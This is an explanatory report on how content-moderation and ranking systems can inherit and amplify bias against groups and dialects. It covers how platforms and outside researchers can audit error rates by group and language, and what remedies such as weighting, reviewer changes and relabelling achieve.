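Some platforms predict whether users will report a post. According to PPC Land, X's published ranking code estimates the chance that a user will like, share, block or report each post, among other reactions. Predicted negative reactions lower the post's score. An analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute found that Twitter's earlier formula also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight.

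This spares people posts they would dislike. But if the predictions differ by person, the feed can hide an abusive post from the people most likely to report it and keep showing it to everyone else. The next table assumes that likely reporters report the post in 2% of views and other users in 0.1%.

| How the feed treats the abusive post | Views by likely reporters | Views by others | Expected reports | Reports per 1,000 views |
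|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows it equally to both groups | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Demotes it for everyone | 100 | 100 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Mostly hides it from likely reporters | 100 | 1,000 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Mostly shows it to likely reporters | 1,800 | 200 | 36.2 | 18.1 |

When the feed mostly hides the post from likely reporters, total views fall by 45% but reports fall by 86%. Dividing reports by views corrects for a smaller audience, as the second row shows, but not for a different mix of viewers, so a platform also needs to record who saw the post.

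The last row could equally describe a harmless post that a feed shows to hostile readers. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that Facebook ranks posts partly by predicting how long someone will look at them. If people linger over posts that anger them, a system like this could show a minority group's posts to more of the group's opponents, who would then report them. Ranking posts lower when they are likely to be reported would counteract this, so the overall effect depends on how the platform weights the two predictions.

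For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for about 11 months in 2022 and 2023. The feed ranks posts in the same order for everyone. The researchers then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts.

Posts near the top attracted comments faster, and a larger share of those comments were "undesired", meaning that a classifier rated them toxic or someone had removed them. A doubling of that share predicted 17% higher odds that a post would still be in the top ten two minutes later, and 3% higher odds that it would still be in the top 50.

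These are correlations, so they don't prove that a higher rank caused worse comments. A heated topic could produce both. Moderators may also watch the top posts more closely, which would increase removals even if the comments were no worse. The study didn't measure user reports, but it suggests that ranking influences how much material from each discussion ends up in moderation records.

### How rarely researchers test remedies over repeated rounds

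A remedy for bias that works on today's data may fail once the system has retrained on its own results. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies (91%) tested their methods only on fixed data, without updating the model. It also cites simulations in which remedies worked at first and then failed.

The 2025 review looked for studies that tested a remedy over several rounds, in a simulation or with live users. Of 347 papers screened, 24 qualified. Thirteen measured only performance (such as how often people clicked), four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Ten included live tests, but only three of those measured fairness.

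There is therefore little evidence about whether a remedy keeps a system fair over time. None of the 24 studies tested a content-moderation classifier, though this is partly because the search terms favoured recommender research.

### Why clicks differ from moderation labels

A click is evidence of what a person likes, and people can like different things without anyone being wrong, whereas a moderation label is supposed to apply a rule. Growing uniformity is therefore a drawback in recommendations but can be a benefit in moderation, where similar posts should receive the same decision. The simulations by Chaney and colleagues are evidence that retraining can change a system's behaviour, but they don't show that retraining makes moderation less fair.

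Clicks are also far more plentiful than moderation labels, which require a reviewer's time. Users in the MovieLens data had rated 166 films each on average, and a platform that records clicks can collect much more data without asking for ratings. In the opening example of 10,000 posts, reviewers judged only 120. A recommender that predicts a group's preferences poorly can quickly gather evidence by showing that group a wider range of items, whereas collecting enough moderation labels in an uncommon dialect may take months.

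Recommendation and moderation systems also differ in how users can correct mistakes. A user can ignore a poor recommendation, and the system records that response automatically, but a user whose permitted post is removed has to appeal. Other users can't respond to a post they can no longer see, so without an appeal or a later check by staff, the platform may never collect evidence that the removal was wrong.

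## Testing a live system for inherited and growing bias

A platform can look for mistaken removals without waiting for appeals by having people label a set of test posts and comparing the classifier's decisions with theirs. But a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions will do well on a test labelled by similar reviewers, whether or not those reviewers were right.

Suppose group B publishes 1,000 permitted posts, and reviewers wrongly mark 100 of them as violating because they misread the group's dialect. One classifier has learned the same error and flags those 100 posts, while a better classifier flags none. Tested against the reviewers' labels, the first classifier appears to make no mistakes and the second appears to miss 100 violations. An engineer who trusted the test would choose the classifier that wrongly flags 10% of group B's permitted posts. A larger test set wouldn't help,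 because the extra labels would contain the same error.

### What Meta's accuracy figures measure

Responding to the Guardian's report in November 2026, Meta said its latest tests showed that on average its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more actual violations, according to the statement quoted by Dupré. Meta had used the same two figures in June, when heise online attributed them to internal tests. The Decoder adds that the tests had been running since March.

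"Mistakes" here probably means wrongful removals, but it could refer to their number or to their share of all removals. *Precision* (2025) says Meta measures accuracy as the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Suppose human reviewers also reach 91%, so that of 1,000 posts they remove, 910 are violations and 90 are mistakes. An AI system that finds 10% more violations correctly removes 1,001 posts. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it wrongly removes 78 posts. If the share of its removals that are wrong is 13% lower, it wrongly removes 85, which is less than 6% fewer than the human reviewers.

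Neither reading gives a false positive rate, which is the share of permitted posts that are wrongly removed. That rate can be very different from the share of removals that are mistakes. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was a mistake, but the company wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Equal precision can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a platform correctly removes 91 posts from each of two groups and wrongly removes 9 from each. Precision is 91% for both. If group A published 9,000 permitted posts and group B published 900, the false positive rates are 0.1% for A and 1% for B.

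Meta's own staff judge these results. The company compares its AI systems with its experienced reviewers, and measures precision by having people relabel a sample of removed posts. Two people may label the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that these people sometimes make mistakes but says this typically doesn't affect the result. That may be true of occasional slips, but a misreading they all share would make models trained on past human decisions look more accurate than they are.

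The 13% average could also hide a worse result for one group. Suppose humans make 100 mistakes, 90 about one group and 10 about another. An AI system that makes 72 about the first and 15 about the second makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more about the second group. Results also vary between types of content. Meta reported in March that one system had reduced the rate of mistakes on adult sexual solicitation by over 60%. If the 13% average includes that system, the reduction elsewhere must have averaged less than 13%. Meta says it checks its models for fairness before deployment, but its description of the process includes no results by language or group.

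### Defining groups and choosing posts

An auditor has to decide which groups to compare before looking at the results, since someone who tries enough groups will eventually find a gap by chance. Language is the least intrusive basis for comparison because software can identify it from the post. Software can also estimate dialect from wording without recording the author's ethnicity. To compare users by religion or sexuality, a platform could ask volunteers for this information and have an outside body store the answers and return only group totals. Guessing these traits for every user would create a sensitive database that the audit doesn't need.

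Putting posts in the wrong group makes the gap between the groups' error rates look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rates in two equally large groups are 13.2% and 8.6%, and software assigns 20% of each group's posts to the other. The auditor would measure 12.3% and 9.5%, so a gap of 4.6 percentage points would appear to be 2.8.

The next step is to draw a random audit sample of posts, regardless of their classifier scores or user reports. The sample must include posts that the classifier blocked at upload, so the platform has to keep copies of them. Drawing a separate sample for each language ensures that there are enough posts to analyse in the less common ones. Limiting the number of posts per author also helps, because an auditor learns less from 50 posts by one person than from 50 posts by different people.

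### Who labels the sample

The people who label the sample need to see the surrounding conversation, but they should not see reports or scores, because a visible warning can change people's decisions, as it did on Wikipedia.

Hiding the scores doesn't remove bias labellers already have. Because there is evidence that reviewers' backgrounds and beliefs can affect their labels, an auditor could have speakers of the dialect label some of the same posts and calculate the gap separately with each set of labels. If the gap appears only with the speakers' labels, the platform's usual reviewers probably share the classifier's bias, or the two groups interpret the policy differently.

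Small labelling errors matter much more when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 randomly chosen posts break the rules, and labellers catch all of them but also wrongly mark 0.5% of the permitted posts. They record about 600 violations, of which 500 are mistakes. Judged against these labels, a perfect classifier would appear to miss 83% of violations. A second check of every post marked as violating would leave only two or three mistakes if its errors were independent of the first check's, but they are not independent when both labellers misread a dialect in the same way.

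### How many posts an audit needs

TikTok's labelling system provides a realistic example of a gap in error rates between language groups. Chen and colleagues tested it on sexually suggestive videos, grouped by the main language of their text. In the worst-performing of the five largest groups, the system wrongly flagged 13.2% of permitted videos, compared with 8.6% across the whole test set.

The number of permitted posts needed from each group is roughly:

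n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 13.2% and 8.6%, n is about 720.

TikTok's test set contained 778 permitted videos. If these were divided equally among five language groups, each would have about 156. Even if the system served all five groups equally well, chance alone would then put the worst group about 2.6 points above the overall rate. The difference of 4.6 points is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not strong evidence that the system treats that language worse. Chen and colleagues say that a broader audit must come before TikTok lets the system accept a larger share of labels automatically.

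The more languages an auditor compares, the larger the gap that chance will produce between the highest and lowest measured error rates. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages that all had a true error rate of 10%. The average gap was 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 with 400.

To allow for this, they recommend shuffling the results between languages thousands of times and checking how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. When they did this for the larger Qwen3Guard model, the gap in false positive rates was 11.2 points, close to the 11.6 expected by chance. The gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, far above the expected 23.5. This is good evidence that the model misses more hate in some languages than in others, but not that its false positive rate differs between languages.

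Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10%, an auditor needs about 200 cases per language to detect a language whose rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. Each kind of mistake needs its own cases, so testing the roughly 80 languages that Meta's earlier systems covered with 800 permitted and 800 violating posts in each would take 128,000 labels, not counting the work of finding the violating posts.

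### Finding rare violations

Finding violations is usually most of the work. If 0.1% of posts break the rules, an auditor must label about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations. With that sample, a measured miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points. Estimates for individual groups would generally be less precise, because each would be based on fewer violations.

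False positives are also rare on a live platform, where most posts are unlike the difficult cases in a test set. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 47,000 permitted posts per group. Labeling a sample of removed posts takes less work, because all the wrongful removals are among them. If 10% of the sampled removals are wrong and the platform removed 10,000 of a group's posts, it wrongly removed about 1,000. Dividing that by the group's 1,000,000 permitted posts gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

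Auditors can find missed violations with fewer labels if they label a larger share of high-scoring posts than of low-scoring ones, then weight each label by the number of posts it represents. The table shows an example with 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules.

| Score | Posts published | Actual violations | Posts labelled | Weight of each label | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
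| Above 0.7 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 2 | 300 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 6 | 50 |
| Below 0.3 | 980,000 | 100 | 9,800 | 100 | 1 |

The auditor finds about 351 violations with 13,800 labels, whereas a purely random sample of the same size would contain about 14. Applying the weights recovers the true total of 1,000 violations (300 × 2 + 50 × 6 + 1 × 100).

The audit is weakest in the lowest band, which contains the violations the classifier recognizes least, and has a 37% chance of finding none of them. If the platform reviews only posts that score above 0.7, it misses 400 of the 1,000 violations, or 40%, but an auditor who found nothing in the lowest band would estimate 33%. If the 100 violations in that band were all coded insults against one group, the audit would probably show little or no problem for that group. To find more of them, the auditor can label more of the low-scoring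 posts that users reported, that a different model rated as harmful, or that contain terms suggested by the targeted group. The auditor must still label some of the remaining posts at random, and weight all the labels to account for the uneven sampling.

### Telling a fixed gap from a growing one

One audit can show that a classifier treats two groups unequally, but not whether the gap is growing. For that, the platform has to repeat the audit after each retraining, with larger samples. With 720 permitted posts per group, a measured gap of 4.6 points has a margin of error of 3.2 points either way, so a fairly large change between audits could be due to chance. To detect that the gap had doubled to 9.2 points, each audit would need about 1,550 permitted posts per group.

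An auditor can compare the old and new versions more precisely by running both on the same posts instead of separate samples. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 132 of 1,000 permitted posts from group B, and the new one flags 150. With separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 25% of the time. With the same posts, the auditor can see that the new version flags 30 posts the old one didn't and no longer flags 12 that the old one did. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The comparison is fair only if engineers keep the test posts out of the training data.

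The auditor also needs new posts, because people change how they write. Suppose the old version's gap is 4.6 points on January's posts and 5.6 on July's, while the new version's gap on January's posts is 6.6. Retraining has added two points on identical posts, and changes in what people write have added one point to the old version's gap.

Labelling standards can change too. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the increase to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. An auditor can detect a change in labelling by mixing posts from earlier audits into each new sample without telling the labellers. If the old posts receive different labels, some of the apparent change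 in the classifier is due to the labelling.

Meta also said it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable, but, as with TikTok's labelling model, violations that both the measuring and enforcement systems miss would go uncounted.

A gap that grows after retraining could have causes other than a feedback loop. Engineers may have changed the model or the policy at the same time, or introduced a bug like the one that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in the last quarter of 2025. To isolate the effect of how posts are selected, engineers could train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of labels from the same reviewers. One copy would learn from posts chosen in the usual way and the other from posts chosen at random. If the gap grows over several retrainings only in the first copy, the selection of posts is the likely cause.

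### Cheaper tests and how they mislead

**Paired posts.** A tester can change only the group named in a post, or rewrite the post in another dialect, and see whether the score changes. This doesn't require a large sample and gives engineers specific examples to examine. But a rewritten post may sound unnatural to people who speak the dialect, and changing the group can change the meaning. A model's training data may also include public test sets such as HateCheck, available since 2021. Variations on one sentence also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated sentences. Sabadin and colleagues had about 140 implicitly hateful cases per language, but these came from about 20 sentence templates, which made their results less precise.

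The same message can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old receiving "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an unknown adult, or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A text-only classifier can't distinguish these cases, and a test that changes only the wording would never reveal this limitation.

A platform could examine posts that score just above its removal threshold. Suppose independent labellers find that 80% of group A's posts there break the rules, compared with 60% of group B's. The platform is then wrong twice as often when it removes B's posts as when it removes A's at the same score, so the score overstates the risk of B's posts relative to A's. This test covers only a narrow range of scores, and biased labels can hide the difference. If the labellers wrongly marked half of B's permitted posts near the threshold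 as violations, the measured rate for B would also be 80%.

**Confirmation rates.** If reviewers confirm a smaller share of the reports about one group's posts, users may be reporting that group unfairly, or the group may attract reports about different things than other groups do. Suppose reviewers confirm every reported threat and 20% of reported insults, whoever posted them. If 50 of 100 reports about group A concern threats and the rest concern insults, reviewers confirm 60. If only 10 of 100 reports about group B concern threats and the rest concern insults, they confirm 28. This difference could arise without any bias from users or reviewers. Biased reviewers can also hide unfair reporting by wrongly confirming the reports.

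**Appeals.** A successful appeal usually identifies a real mistake, but people differ in how readily they appeal. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, A and B, and 100 of A's removals and 200 of B's are mistakes. People in A appeal half of their wrongful removals, people in B appeal a fifth of theirs, and all of these appeals succeed. The platform reverses 50 of A's removals and 40 of B's, so B appears to have suffered fewer mistakes even though it suffered twice as many. Labelling a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed would reveal this discrepancy.

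Appeals are also weaker evidence when the reviewer isn't independent of the original decision. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban by Meta's AI was often through more AI. Meta says people make the final decision on disabled accounts. Both could be true if automated systems reject some appeals before a person sees them. If the system deciding an appeal has learned the same bias as the one that issued the ban, its rejection adds little evidence that the ban was right.

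### What outsiders can check

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish some of the relevant figures. According to the European Commission, these include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation systems, and information about disputes settled out of court. Those disputes are useful because someone outside the company reviews the decision, although only persistent users are likely to pursue one.

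Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rule that they must report their moderation staff by official EU language, along with the staff's qualifications and linguistic expertise. Checkstep (2026), a moderation company, says they must also break down their automated actions by the language of the post. An outsider can therefore look for languages with many automated actions and few reviewers. Finding one would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove bias. A breakdown by language also can't reveal a gap between dialects, since posts in African American English would count as English.

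The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced harmonised reporting periods. Very large platforms published their first reports in the common format in February 2026 and their second in August, according to Checkstep. The format uses the same content categories as the EU's Transparency Database, where platforms record individual moderation decisions and their reasons. The European Commission says this lets anyone check the two for mismatches. But if a reviewer mistakes a friendly greeting for hate speech, both sources will count it as hate speech, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The database also covers only the posts a platform acted on, so outsiders can't use it to calculate miss rates.

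Comparing companies is even harder. TikTok's 99.2% accuracy and Meta's precision of about 91% may differ because the companies define or judge mistakes differently. Even a report on a single platform may include data from others. Meta (2025) notes in a transparency report on Facebook for the first half of 2025 that it could not always provide figures for Facebook alone.

The law also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 21 platforms and two search engines. These audits assess whether a company has met its legal obligations, which is different from measuring its classifier's false positive rate for each dialect. An auditor could confirm that a platform published its error rates and never label a random sample of posts to check whether the classifier makes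 more mistakes on some dialects than others.

Researchers can do some testing without a platform's help. They can save public posts soon after publication, have people label them, and check later which ones have disappeared. They won't see posts that a classifier blocked at upload, and they may mistake posts that users deleted for posts that the platform removed.

The act's data-access provisions could allow a more thorough test. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), approved researchers can obtain internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to fundamental rights. They apply through a national regulator, and a platform can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security. Researchers could ask for the scores and review records needed to measure a feedback loop. If the platform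 has never labelled a random sample, they would also need access to enough posts to label one themselves.

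## Reducing the bias: what each remedy changes and what it leaves

Random samples can help correct a classifier as well as test it, provided engineers keep the training posts separate from the test posts. But random sampling only improves which posts get reviewed. Reviewers may still misread a dialect or follow the classifier's warnings, and old mistakes may stay in the training data, so each of these problems needs its own remedy.

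*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* reviews 24 tests of bias remedies over repeated retraining. The remedy changed how the model learns or predicts in 17 of them and changed the data before training in only two, although much of the bias in moderation comes from the data.

### Weighting detections by their chance of review

Suppose a platform reviews every post that its classifier scores above 0.70 and a random 1% of the rest. Each violation found in the random sample represents about 100 violations, most of which nobody has seen, so engineers count it 100 times, while a violation found above 0.70 counts once. In general, they weight each violation they find by 1 divided by the post's chance of review. Survey statisticians call the weighted total the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

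The same correction can be applied to communities A and B from the section on retraining. Both break the rules equally often, but users report B more, and reviewers wrongly mark 2% of the B posts they see as violations. With a weight of 0.9 on proactive detections, B ended up with 74.9% of the review effort. In 10,000 reviews split this way, reviewers would record 899 violations in B and 251 in A. Dividing each count by the community's share of reviews gives 1,200 for B and 1,000 for A. The remaining difference comes entirely from the reviewers' mistakes.

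The table shows where B's share of review effort settles with this remedy, with reviewers who no longer misread B's dialect, and with both. A fair share would be 50%.

| Weight on detections | No remedy | Weighting only | Accurate reviewers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.7% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| 0.9 | 74.9% | 55.4% | 62.0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 54.5% | Depends on starting records | 50.0% |

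Weighting stops the runaway loop, but B's share stays above 50% because reviewers still rule against too many of B's posts and 62.0% of reports concern B. The platform can't weight the reports the same way because it doesn't know how likely users were to report each post. With weighting, relying more on proactive detection lowers B's share instead of raising it, because the weighted detections are less skewed than the reports.

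Each remedy is better at reducing a different harm. At a detection weight of 0.9, weighting alone cuts the number of B's permitted posts wrongly judged to be violations in 10,000 reviews from 150 to 111, and raises the number of violations found in A from 251 to 446. Accurate reviewers alone would misjudge none of B's permitted posts but would find only 380 violations in A.

Ensign and colleagues propose a version that discards records instead of weighting them. If 90% of patrols go to one region, the police discard the records of 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With 90 discoveries in the first region and 10 in the second, nine records remain from each. In simulations with Oakland's drug records, this rule brought the urn model close to the correct split of patrols. PredPol's own algorithm also came to center on the correct split, although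 its predictions remained noisy.

Discarding is simple because engineers can filter the data without changing the model, but in this example it throws away 82 of 100 records. It also leaves fewer detections to balance the user reports. Unless engineers scaled the remaining detections back up, B's share would settle at 60.7% with equal weights on detections and reports, compared with 58.6% under the weighting remedy. Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution might not work if reports and discoveries don't reflect the true crime rates.

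### When the chance of review is tiny or zero

Weighting is unreliable when the chance of review is very small. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts of a certain kind break the rules.

| Chance of review | Weight of each violation found | Chance of finding none | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 21 |
| 1% | 100 | 61% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95% | 224 |
| 0% | Undefined | 100% | Cannot be estimated |

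In the first three rows, the estimates would average 50 over many samples. But at a 0.1% chance, a single sample usually gives an estimate of zero and occasionally gives 1,000 or more. If the chance is zero, reviewers never find a violation to weight, however many posts the platform reviews elsewhere.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples posts to measure how often users see violations. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, but a small constant keeps the chance above zero. Over a year of daily use, including the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples.

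Selection can also depend too heavily on the score. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, making a post's chance of selection proportional to its score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the margin 2.9 times as wide as it was under proportional selection, because a few low-scoring posts then carried very large weights.

Another Pinterest system sends uncertain posts to reviewers if they score above a threshold. It passes the rest automatically, apart from an audited sample. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, warn that retraining naively on the resulting labels can amplify the model's blind spots. Their system therefore records whether each label came from ordinary review or an audit, and how likely the audit was. They cap extreme weights when estimating the miss rate. Capping a weight of 1,000 at 100 makes the estimate steadier, but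 a violation with that weight then counts for only a tenth of what it should.

Gao and colleagues tested retraining on six months of past data, evaluating the model each time on the following month. If the model had let through the lower-scoring half of posts, it would have missed 21.7% of low-quality posts without retraining and 17.7% after retraining on representative random batches. Retraining on a controlled mixture of representative, uncertain and recent posts reduced the share missed to 13.3%. In a separate test on the last month, the model missed 71.9% after retraining on its own errors, compared with 15.6% after retraining on random batches. The study covered one kind of low-quality content and did not compare groups of users, but its results are a good reason not to train mainly on known mistakes.

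The uncertainty bonus in Meta's review system, mentioned earlier, can also bring neglected kinds of post to reviewers. But a rule that picks only the highest-ranked posts gives the others no known chance of review, so engineers would still need to select some posts at random to calculate weights.

Random review is expensive when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model costs about 95% less than human review, but a small difference between groups in the model's false positive rate can make one group appear to break the rules more often than another.

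Suppose the model catches 90% of violations in two dialects and 0.1% of posts in each break the rules. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted posts in the first dialect and 0.3% in the second, the measured violation rates will be 0.19% and 0.39%. The second group will appear to break the rules twice as often. Engineers can correct this with:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false positive rate)

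Developers need to estimate error rates separately for each dialect, using labels from people who understand it. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score text to help train language models, were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on mainstream English. They didn't test moderation classifiers, but their result is a reason to check whether those classifiers have a similar gap.

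### Changing who labels posts

If reviewers misread a group, the platform can recruit people who understand it better. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders more often saw harm where members did not. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm.

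Showing the surrounding conversation reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. Reviewers' own understanding still matters even when they have more context.

Suvarna and colleagues trained a language model on the group members' labels, and it outperformed the best existing system they tested by 5.5%. They treated those labels as correct in both training and testing, so the result shows that the model learned the group members' judgments, not that it applied a platform's policy better. The posts and conversations were also artificial. The raters belonged to the group a post was about, which doesn't guarantee that they would understand its writer's dialect.

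A more varied pool of moderators can better protect the group that was worse off, but it can also reverse the gap between groups instead of closing it. In Chen and Lee's simulation, a mostly male pool modelled on Reddit's moderators removed 15.0% of the toxicity that men perceived and 12.1% of the toxicity that women perceived. A pool that matched the US population removed 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women.

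Telling reviewers about a post's dialect is cheaper than recruiting new reviewers. In the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, reviewers told the dialect were less likely to consider tweets in African American English potentially offensive. But this remedy changes only new labels, and it depends on software identifying the dialect correctly.

Experience may help too. Chance and colleagues cite research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training.

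### Jury-style models

Platforms can also keep each reviewer's label instead of combining the labels into one. A jury-style model learns to predict how each reviewer would label a post, using information about the reviewer as well as the text. Engineers then choose which reviewers' predicted labels to combine.

The section on labelling described a coded insult that 90% of the targeted group and 10% of everyone else would remove. If the group's share of the jury rises from 20% to 50%, the predicted vote for removal rises from 26% to 50%. If the group's share reaches 75%, the predicted vote rises to 70%. The platform could use a different jury for each rule without collecting new labels.

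*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared an earlier method, jury learning, with a newer model that also predicts individual ratings. The newer model did at least as well on every dataset and trained about twice as fast, usually in 20 to 30 minutes on a single graphics card. Computing power is therefore a minor obstacle compared with collecting enough labels from each group and protecting the reviewers' personal information.

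These tests measured how well a model predicts people's ratings. They don't settle who should be on the jury. A model with little data on a group may replace its members' varied opinions with a stereotype, and a jury can't represent a view that none of the original reviewers held.

### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

When relabelling is too expensive, engineers can try to stop the classifier from using dialect as a clue. Xia and colleagues did this with adversarial training, which sets two parts of a system against each other. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to guess whether it is in AAE. The training has three steps:

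1. Engineers train the encoder and classifier in the usual way.
2. They train the adversary to recognize AAE from the encoder's numbers.
3. They adjust the encoder and classifier so that the classifier still detects abuse but the adversary can only guess. They then alternate between steps 2 and 3.

The results depended on the training data. The table gives false positive rates for tweets in African American English (AAE). The separate sample contained 20,000 tweets, which the researchers assumed were all harmless.

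| Training data | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 tweets | AAE tweets from the same dataset, "abusive" | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| About 100,000 tweets | Separate AAE sample, "abusive" | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| About 25,000 tweets | AAE tweets from the same dataset, "offensive" | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| About 25,000 tweets | Separate AAE sample, "offensive" | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the larger dataset, the method removed about an eighth to a sixth of the false positives, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the smaller dataset, the false-positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. This is a difference of about two tweets, because reviewers had labelled so few of the AAE tweets in that test as harmless, but the method didn't help on the much larger separate sample either.

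Adversarial training can partly hide dialect from the classifier, but it can't supply missing examples of harmless African American English (AAE) or correct the labels. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by no more than about 10 percentage points, and further training sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy.

Xia and colleagues reported false positives only for AAE tweets, so their results don't show how much the gap between AAE and other tweets changed. They also used a small neural network that is now well out of date. Adversarial training may still be useful when a platform can't relabel its data, but better labels address more of the problem.

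### Using a written policy

Applying a written policy directly, as the small language model *CoPE* does, can reduce the influence of reviewers' habits. CoPE's developers accepted a policy only if two differently worded versions of it produced nearly the same labels (an F1 score above 0.9). To pass this check, a platform has to clarify vague rules, which would also help human reviewers.

A small platform could afford to run *CoPE*, which needs only one consumer graphics card and takes less than a fifth of a second per post on a more powerful one. On an outside test of hate speech, its F1 score, which combines missed posts and wrong flags, was 84%, the same as GPT-4o's. On the developers' own test, *CoPE* missed 7% of hate speech and GPT-4o missed 22%, but 11% of the posts *CoPE* flagged were permitted, compared with 3% for GPT-4o. A platform that looked only at F1 scores wouldn't see this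 difference. The developers published no results by dialect or group, so it is unclear whether the method reduces the biases discussed here.

Written rules work less well when violations are subtle. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, tested this on posts that set men and women against each other on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. A language model given the policy but no examples sorted the posts into four risk levels, with precision and recall between 39% and 57% at every level. A platform that uses this approach should therefore start with rules that people can apply consistently, and test the model on each group's posts before removing reviewers.

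### Keeping independent human labels

When reviewers see a classifier's scores, the platform can hide the scores on a random selection of posts and record which labels reviewers assign without them. Suppose reviewers confirm 60% of 900 posts that carry the classifier's warning and 45% of 100 similar posts with the warning hidden. The warning has raised the confirmation rate by about 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. Comparing this effect between dialects would show whether the warning influences decisions about one dialect's speakers more than another's.

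To learn which labels are right, the platform would need experienced reviewers to judge some posts from both sets without knowing which had carried a warning.

Independent labels also help when a language model does most of the labelling. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) warns that label quality can decline unnoticed without a trusted standard. Posts that people have labelled independently can serve as that standard, though the platform has to add new posts as language and policies change.

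Mixing more human labels into the training data may not be enough. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiment with photographs of activities associated with women, raising the human share of new labels from 20% to 50% reduced the share of subjects eventually labelled female only from 97% to 95%.

How engineers turn the model's scores into stored labels can matter more. As in the example of the doctors and nurses, always storing the more likely label can amplify a bias, while drawing labels at random in proportion to the scores keeps it roughly the same. In Taori and Hashimoto's text-generation test, the average number of quotation marks rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling, but more than doubled when the system searched for the most likely text.

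A platform should use these random draws only as training labels, not to decide which posts to remove. The method also preserves any bias already in the scores. If a kind of joke scores 0.60 but only 10% of such jokes break the rules, keeping the share labeled as violations at 60% stops the bias from growing but leaves most of the harm.

### Correcting old labels

When a user wins an appeal, the platform should correct the post's label in the training data. Otherwise, the next classifier will learn the same mistake. But appeals correct more labels for groups that appeal more often. In the example from the section on testing, successful appeals reversed 50 of group A's 100 wrongful removals but only 40 of group B's 200. If engineers correct only those labels, 50 wrong labels remain for A and 160 for B. The total has fallen, but B has gone from twice as many wrong labels as A to more than three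 times as many.

The platform can reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of removals that nobody appealed and giving those labels more weight. If it finds that reviewers have misread a phrase, it can also search for the phrase and relabel the other posts that contain it.

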